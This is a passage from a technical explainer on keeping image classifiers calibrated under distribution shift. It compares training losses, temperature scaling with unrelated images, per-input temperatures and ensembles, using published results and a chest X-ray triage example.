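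The two studies answer different questions, so their results are compatible. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with no pretraining, whereas Lehmann and colleagues mainly compared one kind of pretraining with another, using frozen encoders. They note that EarthShift, which uses real shifts, also found no robustness advantage for satellite pretraining, though it measured only accuracy. It is less clear whether medical pretraining helps medical tasks. The Imperial College study included BiomedCLIP, a foundation model trained on biomedical images, but its main results average BiomedCLIP's results with those of the general-purpose models.

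A team should therefore start from a pretrained network, but test two or three candidates on data from a held-out hospital before choosing one. Published results may not help it choose those candidates. Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers on satellite foundation models and found none that reported a calibration metric.

Later steps are still necessary after pretraining. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned every weight of a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet to find tumours in tissue slides. The model's ECE was 0.067 on the validation slides and 0.163 on the shifted test slides.

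### Changing the training loss

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, −Σ yₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the probability the network assigns to class k, and yₖ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. This loss keeps falling as the probability of the true class approaches 1, so a network that already classifies its training images correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. Three common changes to the loss weaken this effect.

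Label smoothing replaces each label with a mixture of the original label and an even spread over all C classes:

smoothed yₖ = (1 − λ) × yₖ + λ / C

With five classes and λ = 0.05, the target is 0.96 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. Predicting more than 0.96 for the true class raises the loss.

Entropy regularisation keeps the original labels and adds a reward for spreading probability:

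loss = −Σ yₖ log pₖ + α × Σ pₖ log pₖ

The second sum is the negative of the entropy, and entropy is highest when all classes have the same probability. A larger α gives a stronger reward for spreading probability across the classes.

Focal loss gives less weight to cases that the network already classifies with confidence:

loss = −Σ yₖ × (1 − pₖ)^γ × log pₖ

With γ = 3, the weight is 0.125 when the true class's probability is 0.5 and 0.001 when it is 0.9. Raising the probability from 0.9 towards 1 therefore barely reduces the loss. A common version uses γ = 5 when the true class's probability is below 0.2 and γ = 3 otherwise.

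Label smoothing and entropy regularisation don't reward the true probabilities, unlike ordinary cross-entropy, which is a proper scoring rule. One can calculate which output gives the lowest expected loss in a two-class task at the strengths Roschewitz and colleagues used, λ = 0.05 and α = 0.1:

| True rate of the positive class | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Entropy regularisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
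| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.778 | 0.764 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.99995 | 0.963 |

Label smoothing is the most effective at limiting confidence on clear cases, and entropy regularisation is slightly more effective on ambiguous ones. A network that fitted either loss perfectly would be underconfident. Real networks also overfit, which raises their confidence, so the two effects can partly cancel on clean data. If the model is still underconfident, it can tolerate some shift before it becomes overconfident.

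This calculation may explain what Roschewitz and colleagues found when they trained networks from scratch and didn't recalibrate them. Label smoothing and entropy regularisation together gave the lowest ECE of the five training methods on seven of the eight tasks, and the lowest Brier score on six. On the two tasks with new subtypes, the combination's ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither method alone did as well consistently. With fine-tuned foundation models, the combination was best under shift on six of the eight tasks, but it often made calibration on clean data worse.

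After recalibration, no loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy. Results from Zhang and colleagues show how much the comparison can change. They fine-tuned networks on three collections with natural shifts and measured ECE on the shifted test data before and after temperature scaling:

| Training method | Tissue slides | Wildlife cameras | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.122 → 0.062 | 0.150 → 0.036 | 0.419 → 0.057 |
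| Label smoothing | 0.083 → 0.076 | 0.086 → 0.060 | 0.336 → 0.069 |
| Focal loss | 0.063 → 0.037 | 0.078 → 0.077 | 0.287 → 0.041 |
| Dual focal loss | 0.027 → 0.021 | 0.070 → 0.036 | 0.266 → 0.043 |

Dual focal loss is a variant of focal loss that also accounts for the most probable wrong class. Before temperature scaling, cross-entropy had the highest ECE of the four losses in every column. After scaling, it had a lower ECE than label smoothing in all three columns and was level with the best loss on the wildlife images. Dual focal loss kept a clear advantage on the tissue slides, so the training loss can still matter on a particular dataset, but comparing the losses on raw probabilities would exaggerate its importance.

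Cross-entropy is a sensible default if the team has enough labelled source data to recalibrate. Otherwise, label smoothing with entropy regularisation is the best-supported choice, because its raw probabilities under shift were not significantly different from those of the better recalibration methods.

Altering the training images can also help, but results on synthetic corruptions don't reliably predict how much. Zhang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered versions of each image. It cut ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.235 to 0.110 and raised accuracy from 74% to 82%. But on the tissue slides, it raised ECE from 0.122 to 0.170 and lowered accuracy from 87% to 71%.

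### Adding unrelated images to the calibration set

Temperature scaling on clean source data contains no information about how confident the network is on unfamiliar inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues found that a small change to the calibration set made a large difference. The procedure is:

1. Set aside a labelled calibration set from the source data, as for ordinary temperature scaling.
2. Collect unlabelled images that have nothing to do with the task, about 10% as many as in the calibration set. The study used photographs of textures for all eight tasks, including the chest X-rays.
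3. Label each unrelated image with the same probability for every class, 1/C.
4. Fit a single temperature to both sets together, in the usual way.

Adding the unrelated images to the clean ones raises the best temperature, unless the network already gives the unrelated images equal probabilities for every class. Each unrelated image has a label of 1/C for every class, so its cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities are all equal. Higher temperatures move the probabilities closer together, so the loss on these images keeps falling as the temperature rises. At the best temperature for the clean images alone, a slight increase barely raises the loss on those images but lowers it on the unrelated ones.

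For example, suppose a two-class network has a raw-score difference of 3 on each of 100 calibration images. Its confidence and accuracy are both 0.953, so the best temperature is 1. The team then adds ten texture photographs with a target confidence of 0.5, and the score difference on these is also 3. Because all 110 images share one confidence, the best confidence is the average of the targets, (100 × 0.953 + 10 × 0.5) / 110 = 0.911, which requires a temperature of about 1.29. The model is now underconfident by 0.04 on clean images. If a shift lowers accuracy to 0.85 without changing the raw scores, the model is overconfident by 0.06 instead of 0.10.

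In the experiments, adding unrelated images gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score and with every training loss. The difference from ordinary recalibration was statistically significant. The choice of recalibration method to use with the images made little difference, though simple temperature scaling was the most consistent. With fine-tuned foundation models, adding the images also gave the best average of clean and shifted calibration on six of the eight tasks.

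The reason this works under shift has to be inferred. The calibrator can't have learned from textures how a new scanner changes a mammogram, and the method helped whether a task's images were close to the textures in the network's feature space or much farther away. The simplest explanation is that networks tend to be overconfident under shift, and the added images lower confidence on everything. Comparing the method with raising the temperature by a fixed factor would test this. The unrelated images may still have an advantage over a fixed factor, because how much they raise the temperature depends on how confident the network is on unfamiliar inputs.

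If this explanation is right, the method should worsen calibration wherever the model isn't overconfident, such as on clean data, where calibration error did rise on several tasks, sometimes substantially. The method could also hurt a model that is underconfident under shift, like some of the ImageNet classifiers under mild distortion. It also doesn't correct for new class frequencies, which require bias terms.

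Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best amount varied between tasks. They chose 10% because, for most tasks and methods, no other amount gave better calibration on both clean and shifted data. They chose it using the same eight tasks, so their results may be slightly better than a team would get on a new task. The advice applies only to single models, because unrelated images often made the calibration of ensembles worse.

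### Making the calibration images harder

Another way to raise the temperature is to add random noise to the calibration images, as Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021) do in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*. They give each image one of ten noise strengths, chosen so that the network's accuracy falls in roughly equal steps from its usual level to random guessing. They keep the true labels and fit the recalibration method to the noisy images as usual. This approach relies on random noise being a reasonable stand-in for whatever shift occurs later.

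In their own tests on shifts not used for fitting, noisy calibration images lowered the average ECE of temperature scaling for 9 of 11 networks. The average ECE fell from 0.158 to 0.053 for one network on CIFAR-10, but rose from 0.045 to 0.093 for VGG19 on ImageNet. On clean images, networks recalibrated this way were about as badly calibrated as networks that had not been recalibrated.

Isotonic regression kept its calibration on clean images much better than temperature scaling did. It fits a step function that never decreases as the original confidence rises, rather than a single temperature. Tomani and colleagues suggest that temperature scaling isn't flexible enough to calibrate a model on both clean and noisy images. A step function can lower mid-range confidences, which are more common on damaged images, while leaving the highest ones nearly unchanged. This works only if the model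 is less confident on damaged images.

An independent test gave mixed results. Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023), in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, fitted a smooth recalibration curve for a 152-layer ImageNet network, once on clean images and once on noisy ones, and measured ECE on several shifted test sets:

| Test images | Fitted on clean images | Fitted on noisy images |
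|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, most typical photographs | 0.013 | 0.093 |
| ImageNet-V2, matched to the original | 0.045 | 0.054 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.131 | 0.029 |
| Sketches | 0.196 | 0.080 |
| Difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.454 | 0.324 |

In Zou and colleagues' experiments, recalibrating on noisy images improved calibration under severe shifts but worsened it under mild ones. It also worsened calibration on clean test images with all three recalibration methods they tried.

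Zou and colleagues explain this by the number of mistakes in the calibration set. Each confident mistake adds a large amount to the log loss, so fitting on a set with more mistakes produces lower confidence. They tested this by selecting clean calibration images to vary the ratio of wrong answers to right ones. Calibration on ordinary test images was best when the ratio was close to that of the full calibration set, about 0.27, and got worse as the ratio rose or fell from there. Choosing a calibration set therefore means assuming how often the model will be wrong in use. Choosing a noisy set, on which accuracy ranges down to random guessing, means assuming very low accuracy. That assumption was roughly right for sketches but far too low for new photographs of the same kind. Zou and colleagues' method adjusts the assumption using unlabelled target data, which this team doesn't yet have.

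### A different temperature for each input

A single temperature has to work for both a clear X-ray and a blurred one. Several methods try to avoid this compromise by giving each input its own temperature, with higher temperatures for inputs on which the model is likely to be overconfident. They differ in the signal they use to identify those inputs.

Multi-domain temperature scaling, described in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) by Yu and colleagues, uses labeled data that the team already has from known domains, such as different hospitals. The team fits an ordinary temperature for each domain, then trains a simple regression model to predict the temperature from the input. If the best temperatures were 1.2 at one hospital and 1.8 at another, a new X-ray resembling those from the second hospital would get a temperature near 1.8. Yu and colleagues expect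 the method to work in a new domain that is close to one or more of the known ones.

Roschewitz and colleagues left the method out of their comparison and call its need for several domains highly impractical. That criticism seems too strong for a team that already has data from several hospitals, which it needs anyway for testing. The more serious problem is that the new hospital may not resemble the old ones. The team can check for this by fitting the method on all but one of its hospitals and testing it on the one left out. Concept shift is still possible even if the new hospital closely resembles the others.

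Density-aware calibration needs only one domain. It bases the temperature on an input's distance from known images, measured to the nearest neighbours at several layers of the network, and assumes that the model becomes overconfident as inputs become less familiar. It can be added to most other recalibration methods. Its results were uneven on the eight natural tasks, and the paper that introduced it, *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (2023), also reports mixed results. In one of its tables, adding the method to temperature scaling improved the score of 9 out of 12 networks, by 4% at most, but adding it to a form of isotonic regression made the score worse for 9 of the 12.

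Distances could fail as a signal if the features hardly move under shift, because the distance to known images would stay small and the temperature would stay low. This may happen with the satellite encoders, whose features kept much of their arrangement under cloud, but it needs testing because similar arrangements don't guarantee similar distances. Lehmann and colleagues are more hopeful about such signals and suggest basing corrections on a network's features instead of its confidence.

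Energy-based calibration, which Kim and Kwon proposed in 2024, uses the raw scores z instead. The energy of an input is −log Σ exp(zₖ), which is low when at least one score is high. Scores of 5, 1 and 0 give an energy of about −5.0, and scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 give about −1.7. The method fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified calibration images, and another to those of misclassified and unrelated images. It then sets the temperature as:

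T(input) = T₀ − θ₁ × P₁(energy) + θ₂ × P₂(energy)

T₀ is the ordinary temperature, P₁ and P₂ are the heights of the two curves at the input's energy, and θ₁ and θ₂ are fitted on the calibration data. When θ₁ and θ₂ are positive, the method lowers the temperature for inputs whose energy is typical of correct answers and raises it for inputs whose energy is typical of mistakes. This assumes that energy still separates right answers from wrong ones after the shift. If raw scores stay high on degraded images, the energy of those images resembles that of correct answers, and the method may raise confidence when it should lower it.

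Kim and Kwon reported the best results to date on artificially corrupted photographs with an energy-based method, but their method used unrelated images and the methods they compared it with didn't. Roschewitz and colleagues tested both the energy-based method and the ordinary methods with and without unrelated images. When all methods used the images, there were no significant differences between them, and temperature scaling did at least as well as the energy-based method. The evidence therefore suggests that the gain came from the unrelated images, and that a team loses little by using temperature scaling, which is simpler.

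### Training on images without fine detail

The newest of these methods is applied during training. Zhang and colleagues assume that distribution shifts mostly change the fine detail of images, such as noise and texture, and that networks become overconfident by relying on it. Their method removes fine detail from a random share of the training images using JPEG-style compression. Used alone, this made networks underconfident on clean data, with an ECE of 0.115 on CIFAR-10.

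A second step is meant to prevent this. At each training step, the method calculates two gradients, which are the directions of weight change that would raise a given loss fastest. The gradient g comes from the main loss on all the images, and c comes from a smooth version of ECE on the unfiltered ones. Training normally moves the weights against g. If g · c is negative, that move would increase the calibration error, so the method replaces g with:

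g − (g · c / ‖c‖²) × c

This removes only the part of g that conflicts with calibration. To a first approximation, a small enough update then doesn't increase the calibration loss on those training images. This may not hold for new images, because a network can be nearly certain and nearly always right on images it has already seen. On CIFAR-10, ECE still fell from 0.115 to 0.007 on clean test images and from 0.098 to 0.068 on corrupted images. Training took 18% longer than usual.

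The results were less consistent on natural shifts. In the main comparison, the method's ECE on the tissue slides was 0.024, slightly below the 0.027 of the dual focal loss on which it builds. In a separate experiment on the same slides its ECE was 0.011, so a difference of 0.003 between methods is too small to justify choosing one over the other. With the small vision transformer, the method cut ECE on shifted slides from 0.163 to 0.101, but accuracy fell from 82% to 76%, and the dual focal loss alone had a lower ECE of 0.092. When Zhang and colleagues trained on three styles of picture and tested on a fourth, ECE was 0.365 with cross-entropy and 0.204 with their method. Temperature scaling again removed much of the advantage, reducing these figures to 0.151 and 0.139.

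All of these results come from the team that designed the method. The method's central assumption also looks doubtful for some medical tasks. Tiny calcium deposits on a mammogram are fine detail, and they can be a sign of cancer. A change in the patients or in disease frequency may not alter fine detail at all. Until there are independent tests, it makes more sense to compare the method with others at a held-out hospital than to use it by default.

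### Choosing between clean and shifted calibration

Starting from a foundation model improved calibration on both clean and shifted data. Most other methods improve it on shifted data but worsen it on clean data, especially those that raise a single temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues saw this trade-off on five of their eight tasks. There is no general rule for how much calibration on clean data a team should give up, but the requirement it wrote before training contains most of the information it needs to decide.

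The X-ray network has two classes and one threshold, so raising the temperature has the same effect as raising the threshold. The network routes an X-ray automatically if its probability of "not urgent" is above 0.95. If adding unrelated images multiplies the temperature by 1.29, an X-ray needs an original probability above about 0.978 to still be routed automatically. The change affects only X-rays with original probabilities between 0.95 and 0.978, which now go to a radiologist.

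The team can work out when the higher temperature is worthwhile by using the earlier illustrative costs of 10 for an urgent X-ray in the routine queue and 1 for a prompt reading. Suppose these X-rays have an average probability of 0.965, which matches their accuracy on clean data. Routing one automatically then costs 10 × 0.035 = 0.35 on average, so a prompt reading adds 0.65. If a shift lowers accuracy on them to 0.80, routing one automatically costs 2 on average, and a prompt reading saves 1. The higher temperature therefore lowers the average cost if more than 0.65 / 1.65, or about 39%, of these X-rays come from shifted conditions. If an urgent X-ray in the routine queue cost 30 instead of 10, automatic routing would cost 1.05 on average on clean data, and a prompt reading would be worthwhile even without a shift.

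The higher temperature must also leave at least 40% of X-rays in the routine queue. If it doesn't, the team needs a model that separates urgent from non-urgent cases better, because changing the temperature can't improve that separation. The accuracy of 0.80 is a guess until the team measures it, and the best available place to do that is a hospital held out from training and recalibration. The team should compare the ordinary and higher temperatures there, then test the chosen version on data not used to choose it.

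The compromise is necessary only if the team has to use one temperature at every site. The system can identify which hospital each X-ray comes from, so the team can keep the ordinary temperature at the first hospital and use the higher one at the second until it has labels from the second hospital.

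## Averaging several models

A deep ensemble averages the class probabilities from several separately trained networks, predicts the class with the highest average, and uses that average as its confidence. Ovadia and colleagues found deep ensembles more robust to shift than the other methods they compared. An ensemble lowers confidence more selectively than raising the temperature of a single network, which lowers confidence on every image.

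### How averaging lowers confidence

Suppose three networks classify an input as A or B, and give A probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.20. The average is 0.58, so the ensemble predicts A with a confidence of 0.58. The third network alone would predict B with a confidence of 0.80, so the members' own confidences are 0.95, 0.60 and 0.80, with a mean of 0.78.

An ensemble is never more confident than its members are on average. Let pₘ(k) be the probability that member m gives to class k, and let there be M members. Then:

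max over k of (1/M) Σ pₘ(k) ≤ (1/M) Σ (max over k of pₘ(k))

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the members' mean confidence. Each member's probability for the class that the ensemble chooses is at most that member's highest probability, which is its confidence. Averaging over the members gives the inequality.

The ensemble's confidence equals the mean of its members' confidences when they all have the same top answer. If the three networks had given class A 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55, the ensemble's confidence would be 0.70, the same as the members' mean. Averaging therefore lowers confidence below that mean only where members choose different answers. Training on the same source data pushes the networks to agree on images like those in the training set, but not on foggy or blurred ones, so disagreement should become more common under shift.

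The proof covers averaged probabilities, but some teams average the raw scores instead. Suppose two models choose between two classes, and their raw-score differences are 4 and 0. Their confidences are then 0.98 and 0.50. Averaging the probabilities gives a confidence of 0.74, while averaging the raw scores gives a difference of 2 and a confidence of 0.88.

Averaging probabilities also improves the Brier score relative to the average member, on any data:

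ensemble's Brier score = members' mean Brier score − members' mean squared distance from the average

If the true class in the first example is A, the members' squared errors average 0.267 and the ensemble's is 0.174. The difference, 0.094, is the variance of the members' probabilities for A (0.95, 0.60 and 0.20). The ensemble can still have a larger squared error than its best member, and its ECE can be higher than the members' average.

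### Why calibrated members can form an underconfident ensemble

Suppose three networks each answer a two-class question with a confidence of 0.8, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the possible outcomes are:

| Members' answers | Share of cases | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 52% | 0.80 | 0.985 |
| Two against one | 48% | 0.60 | 0.80 |
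| All cases | 100% | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Every member is calibrated, yet the ensemble is underconfident by 0.19. Half of this gap arises because members sometimes disagree, which lowers confidence from 0.80 to 0.70. The other half arises because the majority is right more often than any one member, which raises accuracy. Both effects are smaller in practice because real networks tend to make mistakes on the same images, and both would disappear if the three networks were identical.

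The same accounting works for any ensemble:

ensemble's signed gap = members' mean signed gap − confidence lost through disagreement − accuracy gained by averaging

The second term is never negative, and the third is usually positive. Together they can offset the overconfidence that a shift causes. In this illustration the members are calibrated on clean data:

| Data | Members' mean confidence | Members' mean accuracy | Ensemble's confidence | Ensemble's accuracy | Ensemble's signed gap |
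|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| Shifted | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.63 | +0.03 |

Under the shift, the members become overconfident by 0.14 and the ensemble by only 0.03. The ensemble does better partly because it was underconfident by 0.05 before the shift, as with the underconfident ImageNet classifiers. The rest of the improvement comes from members disagreeing more on shifted images, an effect that a fixed temperature can't reproduce.

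Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. If a disease becomes rarer, models trained on the old frequencies will all give probabilities that are too high, and so will their average. Averaging also can't help when the meaning of the labels changes, or when a new scanner causes the same error in every model.

### What ensembles gained under shift

In the 2019 benchmark, Ovadia and colleagues built each ensemble from ten networks of the same design with different random starting points. They then calculated ECE on every shifted version of each test set. The first number in each cell is the median over those versions, and the second is the upper quartile, which reflects the harsher shifts:

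| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.097 / 0.135 |
| Single network with temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.113 / 0.149 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

On images, the ensemble's advantage over temperature scaling was largest under harsh shifts. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, which reflects milder shifts, temperature scaling had the lower ECE (0.022 against the ensemble's 0.031). This is consistent with the ensemble starting out slightly underconfident, but ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

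The ensemble did not improve ECE on the advertising data, but it had the best AUC and Brier score at most strengths of shift, so its predictions were still more useful overall. Dropout had a better Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values had been replaced at random.

Ensembles were also best at detecting out-of-distribution inputs in a test on bacterial DNA, where the networks were trained on 10 classes of bacteria and also tested on 60 others. But fewer than 65% of the predictions made with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. Separately trained networks can confidently assign the same class to an input that belongs to none of their training classes.

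Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, although adding more helped slightly up to 50. Computation grows in proportion to the number of networks, so there is little reason to use more than five unless the extra computation is negligible.

The evidence from natural shifts comes from *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, which tested ensembles of only three models. Roschewitz and colleagues randomly combined classifiers they had already trained, keeping those trained from scratch separate from those fine-tuned from foundation models. Both kinds of ensemble were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, whichever recalibration method was used. The Brier score improved even more clearly than ECE. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models had much lower calibration error than ensembles of models trained from scratch.

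These ensembles mixed different network designs or different foundation models, whereas the 2019 ensembles repeated a single design. The natural-shift results therefore support averaging varied networks, but are weaker evidence about training the same network three times and averaging the results.

### Whether to recalibrate before or after averaging

A team can fit a temperature for each member and then average, or average first and fit one temperature for the ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues found that fitting temperatures before averaging consistently gave a lower calibration error on shifted data, but fitting one after averaging gave a lower error on clean data for five of the eight tasks.

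In the illustration, calibrated members form an ensemble with a gap of −0.05 on clean data and +0.03 on shifted data. Recalibrating the ensemble on clean data would raise its confidence by about 0.05. If confidence rose by the same amount on shifted data, the gaps would become 0 and +0.08. Recalibrating last therefore removes the underconfidence that would have offset part of the drift toward overconfidence.

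Earlier work by Rahaman and Thiery favoured the opposite order. They got better results on proper scoring rules when they recalibrated after averaging or as part of it, according to *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025). The two findings are compatible if they serve different aims. A team that expects its data to stay the same should recalibrate after averaging, and a team that expects a substantial shift should recalibrate the members first.

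Adding unrelated images to the calibration set was the best method for single networks, but it often made ensembles worse. Calibration under shift worsened on the retinal photographs, mammograms and tissue slides, and calibration on clean data worsened even more. This happened whether the team recalibrated before or after averaging. A likely reason is that averaging already reduces overconfidence, and the unrelated images lower confidence further by raising the temperature. Using both can therefore leave the ensemble underconfident even after a shift. Reporting the signed gap between confidence and accuracy would test this explanation.

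A team that can't recalibrate can train the ensemble members with label smoothing and entropy regularisation. Without recalibration, these ensembles were better calibrated under shift on all eight tasks than ensembles trained with cross-entropy, though their ECE on clean data was worse on five.

### Whether one larger network would do as well

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one member, so its advantage could come from size. Abe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a single larger network can provide the same benefits. If they are right, a team should compare an ensemble with the best single network that uses the same amount of computation, rather than with one of the ensemble's own members.

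The 2019 benchmark gives some evidence against this view, because doubling a network's filters did not help under medium or strong shift. But doubling the filters only roughly quadruples the computation in most layers, while the ensemble multiplied it by ten. Larger networks also tended to be worse calibrated in the Imperial College study, which suggests that size alone is not enough, at least for networks trained from scratch.

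Neither result is conclusive for pretrained networks. A larger pretrained network is often more accurate, which is also one of the benefits of an ensemble. The X-ray team should therefore include a larger pretrained network in its comparison at the held-out hospital, if one is available that takes similar compute to run.

### When the members are too similar

Fine-tuning creates a more serious problem for ensembles. Networks trained from scratch start from unrelated random weights and can reach quite different solutions. Zhou and colleagues point out that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to settle close together, in the same low-loss region. They then make similar mistakes, so averaging them helps much less than averaging networks trained from scratch.

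This similarity was extreme in the satellite benchmark, where Lehmann and colleagues trained five linear layers with different random seeds on top of each frozen encoder and averaged their probabilities. At cloud strength 3, averaging lowered ECE for 11 of the 15 trained encoders and raised it for the other four. The average fall was about 0.02, from about 0.33. At strength 5, ECE fell for only nine encoders.

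This design limits how much the five layers can disagree, for two reasons. First, they all receive the same features from the encoder, so if cloud makes a forest's features resemble a lake's, every layer gets the same misleading input. Second, training a linear layer with cross-entropy is a convex problem, so different starting points can't get stuck in separate local minima. With a penalty on large weights, there is a single best solution, and the layers differ only to the extent that training stops short of it or moves randomly around it.

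Calibration nevertheless improved a great deal for some encoders. At strength 5, ECE fell by 0.15 for Clay and by 0.18 for OLMo-Base, two of the satellite encoders. It isn't clear that averaging caused this, because the team fitted the single layer with one optimisation method and the five layers with another. A different method can produce smaller weights and therefore lower confidence. Comparing the average with one of its five members would separate the two effects.

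The result is therefore weak evidence against ensembles in general, but it does show that a team can't expect much from repeating only the last part of a network, which takes the least compute. Starting the members from different pretrained models, as in the Imperial College study, is a better choice.

### Cheaper substitutes

Even the smallest ensemble doubles the computation for each prediction. Asymmetric Duos, which Zhou and colleagues proposed, reduce the extra cost to about 10–20% by pairing a large network with a much smaller one. In one example the large network needs 15 billion operations per image and the small one 1.6 billion. The system adds their raw scores with two fitted weights:

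combined scores = a × large network's scores + b × small network's scores

The team fits a and b by minimising log loss on validation data, much as in temperature scaling. If the small network doesn't help, b can fall to zero. Suppose a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, and the large network has a raw-score difference of 4 on two images, so it would give both the same confidence on its own. If the small network's difference is 2 on the first image, in favour of the same answer, the combined confidence is 0.98. If its difference is −1 on the second, in favour of the other answer, the combined confidence is 0.95.

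Adding a small network to a large one improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones on all the datasets tested, including newer ImageNet-style photographs and wildlife images from new locations. Equal weights, however, clearly reduced accuracy when the second network was very small. The pairs also barely improved ECE over a large network that already had temperature scaling. The method is therefore useful for deciding which cases to defer, but there is little evidence that it keeps probabilities calibrated under shift. The weights are set using clean data, which don't show which network will perform better under shift.

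Shared-weight ensembles put several members inside one network. The simplest version copies the last layer or layers, trains the copies together, and averages their outputs, which adds only a small fraction of the original compute. Zhou and colleagues report that the benefits are weaker and less consistent than those of deep ensembles, and that single networks sometimes do better under shift. Other versions share weights throughout the network, but typically need a special design and training from scratch, so a team can't apply them to an existing pretrained model.

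Dropout at test time needs only one set of weights. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If the system keeps doing this in use, it can run the network repeatedly, with different units off each time, and average the results. A cheaper version applies dropout only just before the last layer, so that the rest of the network runs once. A Bayesian last layer is similarly cheap: it learns a range of values for each weight in the last layer and averages over samples from that range. Ovadia and colleagues tested all three, with these median and upper-quartile ECEs on shifted data:

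| Method | Computation per prediction | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 10 networks | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.100 / 0.141 |
| Dropout throughout | 128 runs of one network | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.085 / 0.116 |
| Dropout before the last layer | 1 run, last layer repeated | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.100 / 0.136 |
| Bayesian last layer | 1 run, last layer repeated | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.127 / 0.162 |

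Dropout throughout the network was the strongest substitute for an ensemble. It matched the ensemble on typical CIFAR-10 corruptions and had the lowest ECE on the advertising data, but it did worse than the ensemble under harsh image corruptions. On ImageNet its median Brier score was 0.754, worse than the single network's 0.733, so its lower ECE came with less informative predictions. Dropout needs less storage and training than an ensemble, but not necessarily less computation in use. In a test on CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from the first five runs, which take about as much computation as running five networks.

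The methods applied only to the last layer needed much less compute but did little to improve calibration. On CIFAR-10, both had a slightly higher median ECE than the single network. They have the same weakness as the five satellite layers, because every sample has the same earlier layers.

Distance-aware last layers are meant to overcome this by lowering confidence when an input's features lie far from those of the training data. Such a layer can be a Gaussian process whose similarity measure depends on distance. Lehmann and colleagues first tried such a measure, but the fits were unstable for several encoders. The results they reported are for a linear measure instead, so they do not really test distance-awareness. Like density-aware calibration, these layers could also fail if shift hardly changes the features.

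### When an ensemble is worth its cost

An ensemble makes most sense when the team expects a substantial shift, has no labels from the deployment setting, and can build models that differ from one another. The choice also depends on the price of computation relative to the consequences of a wrong decision. A hospital that reads a few hundred X-rays a day can run three networks on each one for far less than the cost of a radiologist's time. An advertising system has to score huge numbers of adverts quickly, and in the 2019 benchmark an ensemble did not lower ECE for that task.

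For the X-ray network, an ensemble of three may need no extra training, because the team already had reason to fine-tune two or three pretrained candidates to choose one. It can instead fit an ordinary temperature for each of three candidates, without the unrelated images, and average their probabilities. The test at the held-out hospital should compare this ensemble with the best single candidate, recalibrated with the method suited to a single network.

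The team also needs to check how many X-rays still join the routine queue. With three members, the average can exceed the threshold of 0.95 only if every member gives "not urgent" more than 0.85, because the other two can contribute at most 1 each. An X-ray with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.80 averages 0.93, so it goes to a radiologist. This caution helps with images from an unfamiliar machine, but on ordinary images it may send too many cases for a prompt reading and miss the 40% minimum. If so, the team can fit another temperature to the averaged probabilities at the first hospital, where the data match the calibration set, and leave the average unchanged at the second.

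## Recalibrating with data from the deployment setting

Once the X-ray network is running at the second hospital, the team gets unlabelled images immediately and labels within five days. The team can use both to improve its correction, which so far relies only on the first hospital's data. Unlabelled images help only if the team assumes something about how labels depend on images at the second hospital.

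### What unlabelled data cannot show

Afrin and Shihab prove this limit with two imaginary target populations. Every case in both has the same input and gets the same output from the model, but 25% of cases are positive in population A and 75% in population B. A method that uses only labelled source data and unlabelled target data has identical information in both, so it must return the same probability q. Its error is |q − 0.25| in A and |q − 0.75| in B. A q of 0.5 gives an error of 0.25 in both populations, and any other value gives a larger error in one of them, so no such method can guarantee an error below 0.25.

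More unlabelled data would not help, because the two populations would still look the same. Labelled source data would not help either, because nothing in the proof links the source labels to the target labels. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) likewise calls adaptation "underspecified" without an assumption that relates the two distributions. The usual assumptions are covariate shift and label shift, and they lead to different corrections.

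### Reweighting the source data under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the expected loss on an input x, L(x), is the same at both hospitals, and only the frequency of each input differs:

target loss = Σ Pₜ(x) × L(x) = Σ Pₛ(x) × w(x) × L(x), where w(x) = Pₜ(x) / Pₛ(x)

Pₛ and Pₜ are the source and target distributions of inputs. The second step multiplies and divides by Pₛ(x), so it is valid only if every kind of input in the target data also occurs in the source data. The team can then recalibrate on its old labelled images by importance weighting, which means minimising the log loss with each image weighted by w(x).

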